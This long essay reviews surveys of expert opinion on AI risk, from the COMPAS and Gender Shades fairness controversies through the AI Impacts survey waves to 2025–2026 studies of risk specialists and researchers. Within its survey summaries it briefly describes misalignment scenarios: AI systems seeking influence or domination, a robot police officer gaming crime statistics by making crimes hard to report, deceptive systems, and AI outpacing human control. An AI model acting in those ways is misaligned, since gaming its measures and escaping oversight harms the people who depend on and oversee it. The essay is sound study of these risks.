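In May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems" appeared, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The reporters took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. Among those who were not charged, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

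Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants did go on to reoffend, by ProPublica's measure. Both sides had their numbers right. They were using different definitions of fairness, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both when one group reoffends more often than the other. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the conflict in a formula:

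false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but get flagged anyway. Suppose v and s are both 0.6 in two groups, so that by Northpointe's standard the score is fair. Half of the first group reoffends and a fifth of the second:

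First group: 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

Second group: 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. Better programming cannot remove the conflict as long as the reoffending rates differ and the score makes mistakes, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. As with the cleaning robot, researchers could now work on a moral worry as a technical problem.

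Two years later Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These were the error rates:

| System | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
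|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column might have thought Microsoft's system quite good. The audit named products and gave numbers that the companies could check, though it didn't measure what happens when a shop or police force relies on such a system. A follow-up audit found that all three companies had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women.

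Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now called FAccT. The conference grew out of workshops that had begun in 2014, and it gave computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists a place to publish together on these harms.

At the same conference in 2021, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors presented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They argued that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy, and that the training text was full of prejudice and too vast for anyone to document. They also warned that people would read meaning into fluent text that a model had stitched together from patterns. Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute with managers who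 wanted the paper withdrawn or Google employees' names taken off it. Her departure, which Google called a resignation and she called a firing, made the paper famous well beyond the conference. Even Burden and colleagues, in their history of existential safety, call language models "stochastic parrots".

By 2021, present-day harms had embarrassed some companies and were the subject of a conference and a body of theorems. There seems to be no survey from these years of how fairness researchers ranked AI risks, so it's only a reasonable guess that they would have put these harms first.

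### What safety researchers feared in 2020 and 2021

For safety researchers there are surveys. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and published a summary of the 75 replies in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to give the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

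- Superintelligence: a single system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking: training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the example of a robot police officer that lowers the crime rate by making crimes hard to report.
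- War: advances in AI make a war between humans far worse, or help to cause it.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.
- Other scenarios.

None of the scenarios dominated. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". The medians for the named scenarios were similar even though many respondents thought some scenarios likelier than others. For each one, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three. The median respondent's confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (completely certain).

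But the first three scenarios are all forms of misalignment, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. If the list had offered misalignment as a single entry, it would very probably have come first by a wide margin. Whether this group had a leading risk in 2020 therefore depends on how finely the list divides misalignment. The answers for "other" are just as relevant to forecasting. Respondents gave these unlisted scenarios the highest median, 20%, and most of those they described in comments had never been written up in public.

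In the survey, 69% of respondents also said they gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than they had in their first year in the field. This suggests a real move away from the scenario that had made the field famous, and four of the five named scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. But respondents may not have remembered their earlier views accurately. And since the probabilities had to add up to 100%, hearing about a plausible new scenario would lower the share for superintelligence even if a respondent found it just as frightening as before.

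In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a shorter survey of people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons:

| Reason | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

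These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, where the median estimate for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, which was supposed to include war and misuse. A part can't be more likely than the whole, so the two groups of respondents must have differed or the questions must have led them to different answers, and probably both. MIRI's staff were far more pessimistic than anyone else, with a mean of 80% for the second reason, and they made up about a fifth of the people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, compared with one in 43 in the earlier survey. Bensinger asked respondents for a number, while the earlier survey had them pick from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal.

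Even insiders predicted their colleagues' views poorly. In 2017 Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome much like the first one in the table. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did, though some may have changed their minds in the meantime. Another forecaster guessed too low, expecting a median of 10% for that question when the actual median was 20%.

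### The two letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 the following March. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. The letter combined concerns about propaganda, job losses, and the loss of control of civilisation to nonhuman minds.

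The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support. Within days, the researchers who wrote it objected that the letter was about imaginary powerful minds, while real companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands.

The second letter was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Compared with the 2015 letter, this was a remarkable change in what prominent researchers would sign. The statement doesn't clearly show that misalignment was their leading concern, because it gives no cause for the extinction, and someone who expected terrorists to build a virus with AI could also have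 signed it.

### The distraction argument

In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. Price quotes its main points in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors thought that fear of an all-powerful machine distracted from the real issues and helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

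Critics of the extinction debate make several claims of this kind. The simplest is that politicians, funders and journalists have limited time and money, so work on superintelligence leaves less of both for biased software. Another concerns the motives of the people who build AI. An essay in Undark points out that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm their products already do. A third is that dramatic stories get more attention than they deserve. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that books such as Bostrom's make advanced AI easy to talk about, which doesn't make it the greatest risk.

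The opposing case is that the two concerns share causes. In the conversation that Conn introduced, Amodei told the risk researcher Seth Baum about Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas. Most people would class that as a present-day harm, but Amodei also saw it as a safety failure of the kind that motivated "Concrete Problems", because nobody at Google had intended it and the fault lay in the classifier and its training data. Present-day harms can also contribute to future ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include systems that already exist. Burden and colleagues mention one possible route, in which AI damages people's ability to deliberate and so leaves humanity worse at handling other dangers. On that view, false information is a present-day harm that also contributes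 to later catastrophes.

Price also argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. One could object that this reasoning lets anyone demand attention for any story that is terrible enough, but Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are nowhere near tiny. Price co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge and so isn't neutral, but the argument seems sound within its limits. It supports keeping extinction on the agenda without showing that it should come first, and Price wants people to care about both kinds of risk.

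Whether misalignment and present-day harms compete for money and people depends largely on whether they share remedies as well as causes. Some remedies may serve both, such as a method for finding out why a model made a decision, which could help a wrongly scored defendant and might also expose a deceptive system. The 2015 grants paid for work on both concerns. Other remedies help mainly with one. A better audit of face recognition does little about an intelligence explosion, and someone jailed because of a bad risk score gets no help from research on superintelligence. Where the remedies differ, the two concerns do compete, at least in the short run.

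### Testing the argument on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks. If the argument were right, people who had read about the threat to humanity should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

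Headlines about extinction mostly didn't distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and raised the ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of how much impact immediate harms would have by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this drop fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051, where the limit is 0.05). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

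Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates this result when it says the study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants were members of the public who answered questions straight after reading a few headlines. They could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a funder with a fixed budget can't give every project more money. The critics were mainly worried about politicians, funders and journalists, so a test of their claim would have to count hearings, grants and articles.

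## Repeated surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016

The prominent people who argued in public about extinction and present-day harms in 2023 were not chosen as a sample of researchers. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best record of what less famous researchers thought over the same years. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions each time. Because all four waves took place before 2025, the results are useful for seeing how opinion changes, but not for finding out what researchers fear now.

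### The four waves

Each wave went to people who had recently published at leading AI research venues. The first two used only NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors because another survey was using the rest. In 2023, it wrote to everyone it could find and added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

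| Wave | Venues | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | top AI venues | tens of thousands | 1,580 | probably under 10% |

The number of invitations for 2022 is calculated from the response rate, and the number for 2023 excludes 1,607 addresses that didn't work. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about AI. In 2023, AI Impacts first offered $50 to a small group. Many more people replied than in an unpaid group of the same size, so it offered the money to everyone. Critics still dispute how well the respondents represent the field.

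Adding four venues doesn't seem to have changed the results, though it could have done so even if nobody had changed their mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, compares authors from the two original conferences with those from the other venues, and the two groups' forecast dates for human-level AI were about three months apart.

In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of the 2024 wave as "coming soon". They have since come out, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The same page calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 wave had 1,200 more respondents. AI Impacts lists no later wave.

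### What stayed still and what moved

The central question is nearly the same as Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents are asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The first three waves allow a direct comparison. The paper gives some of the figures only for the two later ones.

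| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Human-level AI, year with a 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Human-level AI, year with a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
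| Full automation of labour, year with a 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, year with a 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median for an extremely bad outcome has been 5% every time, which is the result people usually quote. It hides a fall between 2022 and 2023, when fewer respondents gave high answers. The share giving at least 10% dropped by ten percentage points. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of that difference is:

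√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) ≈ 0.023

The fall is too big to be sampling noise, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points. It is also surprising, because developments between the two waves seemed likely to make respondents more worried. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, hundreds of prominent people signed the statement on extinction, and respondents' estimated date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier.

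Part of the fall may reflect a difference in who finished the survey. Only 73% of respondents finished it in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were mostly people who found the subject far-fetched, the 2022 figures were too high and opinion changed less than the table suggests. The 2023 mean of 9% is close to the 8% that 29 of the most-cited AI authors gave Müller and Bostrom a decade earlier.

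Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome halved, while the median for an extremely bad outcome didn't change. Support for giving AI safety research more priority rose from about half of respondents to two thirds over the same period. It rose by only two more points in the year of ChatGPT and the open letters, which is well within the noise.

On this measure, most of the change in expert opinion came before the events that made AI risk widely known, which counts against the view that dramatic public events move expert opinion. The survey can't show when between 2016 and 2022 the change happened, or why.

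### Dates for human-level AI

Respondents answer questions about two versions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is possible when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not whether employers would use the machines.

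Grace and colleagues ask each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, and fit a smooth curve to them. They then average the curves and take the year when the average reaches 50% as the group's date. If three respondents give a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance by 2047, the group's date is 2047, though only one of them would have given that year as their own 50% date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

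By this method, the forecast date for human-level AI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. The second change is statistically significant and is the largest clear change of opinion in the series.

In 2023, respondents expected full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that can do every task, and in 2022 the gap was over a century. This is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. The predicted date for full automation also moved from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, partly because only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Any one of these dates is therefore weak evidence for a forecast.

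Even the more reliable date, the one for human-level AI, depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, some respondents named the year for a given probability, and their combined answers put an even chance of human-level AI 17 years away. Others gave the probability for a given year, and their combined answers put an even chance 34 years away. Even 34 years was sooner than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, so the move towards earlier dates still holds.

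Predictions for particular tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents in 2023 expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. They expected most of the tasks later than respondents had in 2016.

In 2023, respondents thought AI was 22 years away from proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 years away from solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By late 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems. Respondents whose predictions were wrong by two decades may since have changed their minds, in either direction, about how dangerous AI is. The 5% median from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what the same people would say today.

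Their views on the pace of development may also have changed. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the near-even split of 2023 is probably out of date.

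### A similar survey in 2019

Between the 2016 and 2022 waves, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Of the 2,652 researchers they contacted, 524 (20%) took part. The population was much the same as in those two waves, and one question used the same five long-run outcomes.

Grace and colleagues report that the 2019 median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20%, the same as in 2016. In chronological order, the medians for an extremely bad outcome are 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%, so worry appears to have dipped around 2019 and risen again by 2022.

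The dip in the median could reflect a real change in opinion, but there are more ordinary explanations. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 2% when a fairly small share of respondents choose a lower one. The preceding questions may also have affected the answers. One survey between two others is too little evidence to establish that opinion dipped, and a forecaster who used it to estimate how often opinion reverses would be counting a reversal that may not have happened.

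The 2019 survey is more useful for dating the rise in support for safety research. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues report that a strong majority of the 2019 respondents wanted AI safety to be given higher priority, compared with 49% in 2016. If the two questions are close enough to compare, most of the rise had happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

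### The 2023 ranking of concern

In 2023 the survey included a list of eleven scenarios for the first time, and 1,345 respondents rated whether each deserved "no", "a little", "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. The table ranks the scenarios by how many respondents chose "extreme". The last column combines "substantial" and "extreme", but the paper gives exact combined shares for only six scenarios.

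| Rank | Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
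| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People interact with each other less because they spend more time with AI | over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | Very powerful AI systems have the wrong goals, and people make fewer of the decisions | over 30% |
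| 11 | Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives | over 30% |

False information was the leading risk for the researchers surveyed in October 2023, whether the ranking counts only "extreme" answers or "substantial" ones as well. The order below it depends on which answers are counted. For example, engineered viruses and other dangerous tools overtake inequality when "substantial" answers are included.

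Biased systems and misaligned goals, the subjects of that year's public dispute, ranked sixth and seventh. Both sides had mentioned false information, but neither had made it the main issue, so anyone guessing the researchers' top risk from the open letters would probably have been wrong.

An opinion poll would have been a better guide to the researchers' top concern. In a 2023 YouGov survey of the American public, the most common concern was also the spread of misleading video and audio deepfakes, at 85%. Researchers and the public may have reached the same conclusion independently. But the question about concerns covers politics and society, which a computer vision specialist knows little more about than other newspaper readers do, so the researchers' ranking may partly reflect what was in the news.

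The wording of each scenario matters too. The seventh is an extreme version of misalignment that includes an AI system developing and using powerful weapons, and the ninth is an extreme version of job loss in which most people lose all economic power. The first requires only that false information becomes easier to spread, which had arguably happened already. Grace and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain why only 47% of respondents were seriously concerned about automation, when 68% of American voters in another poll were concerned about mass unemployment.

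### How a low-ranking risk can still have a 5% chance of extinction

The two scenarios with misaligned goals ranked seventh and tenth, yet the median respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. These answers came largely from the same people, since about half of the respondents saw the list of scenarios and nearly all of them answered some version of the extinction question.

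The main reason is probably that a rating of concern isn't a calculation of expected harm. Suppose a respondent is nearly certain that deepfakes will damage elections and thinks there is one chance in twenty that AI wipes out humanity. They can tick "extreme" for deepfakes because the harm is almost sure to come, and "a little" for misaligned goals because it most likely won't. Someone who multiplied probability by harm would get a very different ranking:

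0.05 × 8 billion people = 400 million expected deaths

By that calculation, extinction would rank first by a wide margin. But nobody asked respondents to multiply, and a four-point scale couldn't have recorded the result.

A second reason is that extinction can have causes other than misaligned goals. A respondent could attribute the whole 5% to terrorists with an engineered virus and express that worry under the fifth scenario. This can't be the full explanation, because respondents didn't dismiss loss of control when asked about it directly. AI Impacts gave a random group of respondents a version of the question that named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and their median was 10%, higher than the median for extinction from AI in general. A particular cause can't be more likely than all causes together, so the wording must have influenced the answers.

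The time limits also differ, though that seems to explain only a little. The ratings of concern cover thirty years, and in 2023 the group gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 24 years, so many respondents could expect the worst dangers to come after the thirty-year period. But another version of the extinction question covered only the next hundred years, and the median was still 5%. Respondents could consistently give both answers if they put most of the risk several decades away, but they had not put it in the very distant future.

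AI Impacts adds that AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than extinction, and that some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could describe a permanent dictatorship without human extinction. Some of the 5% may therefore belong under the third scenario, authoritarian control, which ranked high.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. More than half of respondents to another question said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. A researcher can think the public worries about the wrong things and still give catastrophe a 5% chance.

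Researchers who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought about them little or very little. This might mean that the typical answer will rise as more researchers are forced to think about the subject. It might equally mean that those who think about it were already worried.

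### Which displacements the series can show

In the survey's first two waves, before 2023, respondents did not rate different risks on the same scale, so the results can't show whether false information had just moved into first place or had been there for years. Job loss may have ranked first in 2016, for example, and bias in 2018.

The earlier waves do show growing concern about one risk, misalignment. Since 2016, the survey has presented a description of the problem by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". By 2022, respondents rated the problem as more important, more valuable to work on and harder than they had in 2016. Because the earlier waves didn't include similar questions about other risks, they can't show whether misalignment overtook any of them.

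The 2024 wave should provide the first real test of whether the ranking changes, because AI Impacts uses almost identical questions every year. If it kept the eleven scenarios, comparing its ranking with the previous one would show whether false information stayed first among machine-learning authors, though only over one interval of about a year.

In 2023, false information ranked first on the combined measure by seven percentage points. That lead is too large to be sampling error with 1,345 respondents, but a change of opinion could close it. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome had moved by ten points in the previous year. The runner-up, manipulation of public opinion, is so similar to false information that a swap between the two would count as a displacement but give a government or funder little useful information. A move by engineered viruses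 or misaligned goals from the middle of the list to the top would be far more informative, and would need a much larger change of opinion.

Some risks can't rank first because they aren't listed separately among the eleven scenarios. Automated AI research is missing, although it worried most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025. Cyberattacks have no separate entry, but a respondent could count them under the scenario about dangerous groups with powerful tools.

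Other questions in the series give evidence about automated AI research. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. Respondents also expected machines to take over the work of AI researchers sooner than they had expected in 2016, but the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants later.

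Many machine-learning researchers therefore took the feedback loop seriously well before 2025, but the survey had no question about whether it frightened them. Respondents could add a risk of their own under "other", and 115 of the 1,345 did. Of those 115, 75% rated the risk they added a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. With a fixed list, a new leading risk would first appear among these write-in answers, and somebody would have to read them to notice it.

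## What different expert groups rank first in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts has published nothing later than its 2024 wave, so evidence of what experts fear now has to come from surveys of other groups. These groups rank different risks first. Some of that is probably real disagreement, but some may be due to differences in the questions, since hardly any two of the studies asked the same one.

### AI risk specialists

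The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to a current ranking of all AI risks. It ran from September to November 2025, with 272 specialists in AI risk and governance. For each risk they knew about, participants estimated how bad the harm would be by 2030 in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

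| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power concentration | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The range in the last row follows from two other results. With mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five still had more than a 10% chance. False information was not among those five.

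Three risks tie for first place, and the other two are so close behind that the order may not be statistically meaningful. The order also depends on which column is used to rank the risks. Sorted by chance of catastrophe, false information drops out of the top five, well behind misalignment at about 17%. With mitigations, environmental harm shares the highest figure, 12%, with dangerous capabilities and weapons, and inequality and unemployment follows at 11%. Participants apparently expected sensible precautions to do more about a race between developers than about the energy and resources that AI consumes. Another explanation, from Saeri and colleagues, is that higher estimates had more room to fall.

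The estimated one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years is high partly because the definition includes $100 billion in damage, even if nobody dies. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI harms already cost more than that every year. Forecasting tournaments that required 800 million deaths for an event to count produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and people who choose to study a danger are likely to worry about it more than others do.

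In the separate question about participants' top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power concentration (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have received:

3 / 24 = 12.5%

The leading risk did about twice as well as that, and nearly three quarters of participants still left it out of their top three.

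Which risk ranks first again depends on how the list divides the risks. This list has separate entries for false information that AI spreads by accident, disinformation that people spread on purpose, and the loss of a shared sense of what is real. Merging the last two would very likely put them ahead of weapons and cyberattacks, since it would only require that at least 4.7% of participants chose the loss of shared reality without also choosing disinformation. But the entry for weapons and cyberattacks overlaps just as much with the one for dangerous capabilities, and merging those two might put weapons back in first place.

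### AI researchers in general

Most AI researchers don't specialise in risk, and the best evidence on what worries them is more than two years old. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Of the 4,260 in the final sample, 3,718 answered the open question about their main worry.

Malicious use and misuse were the most common answers, at about 10% each. Next were misinformation (8.8%), job losses (7.1%), the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%), hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%). Privacy, unreliable performance, bad regulation, and alignment and control had 4.0% each, and power concentration had 3.9%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%. Some people worried that progress might stall (1.0%), and others said nothing worried them (1.4%).

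Automated AI research had no code of its own. The closest codes were "advanced AI" (2.0%) and the speed of development (1.6%). Even if every answer under both had been about self-improving systems, the total would have ranked well below misinformation.

About half of the respondents (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. If everyone in the second group changed their minds and answered like the first, the overall figure would still be only about 5%, half the figure for malicious use. Existential risk could rank first among these respondents only if those who already expect AGI also became more worried about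 it.

The sample is large but may not be representative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, and 5,318 of them (5.3%) finished the survey. The 7.6% response rate they report also counts people who started the survey but didn't finish it.

Researchers' views on the pace of AI development may have changed since the 2024 survey. In that survey, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a much stronger position than rejecting "as quickly as possible", so if the two samples were similar, opinion has changed a lot. A forecaster would need the new survey's sample, dates and exact wording before counting it as a change. The result also doesn't show which risk researchers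 rank first, since they could want a slowdown because of jobs, weapons or self-improving systems.

### Researchers interviewed about automated AI research

The strongest evidence that automated AI research has become a leading concern comes from interviews by Field and colleagues in August and September 2025. Of the 25 researchers they interviewed, 20 put it among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

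Describing automated AI research as "among the most severe" risks doesn't rank it first. Many participants went further and called it the main driver of AI risk, but the interviewers didn't give them a list of risks to rank. Participants also knew the topic was automated AI research, and had already spent much of the interview discussing how it might happen.

Apart from the worry that it amplifies every other risk, participants' most common fear was that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it, which came up in 17 of the 25 interviews. Six participants feared that whoever automated research first would gain a permanent lead, and six feared that people would lose their jobs or their relevance. The paper's abstract lists power concentration as one of the most frequent concerns, which is hard to reconcile with a count of six interviews.

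Company researchers mostly thought that steadily improving current methods would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected existing trends to be enough, according to Field's follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026). The participants at frontier companies all said that they regularly discussed the subject at work and that their employers encouraged these discussions. One participant said that raising it among academics could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

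Participants suggested several reasons for the split:

- People who believe in the technology leave universities to work at AI companies.
- Company researchers have watched their own systems exceed expectations again and again.
- AI companies have to impress investors, and so have a reason to exaggerate.
- Academic culture rewards criticism, and the field remembers decades of broken promises.

Outsiders should give company researchers' opinion extra weight if the main reason for it is what those researchers have seen, and discount it if the main reason is recruitment or investors. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations, and all of them are probably partly true.

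Views may also differ by region. A professor from China said that people there generally consider an intelligence explosion to be years away, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. That is one person's impression, but few of the surveys can be used to check it. In the Delphi study, for instance, 79% of participants came from Europe or North America.

### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on existential security. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

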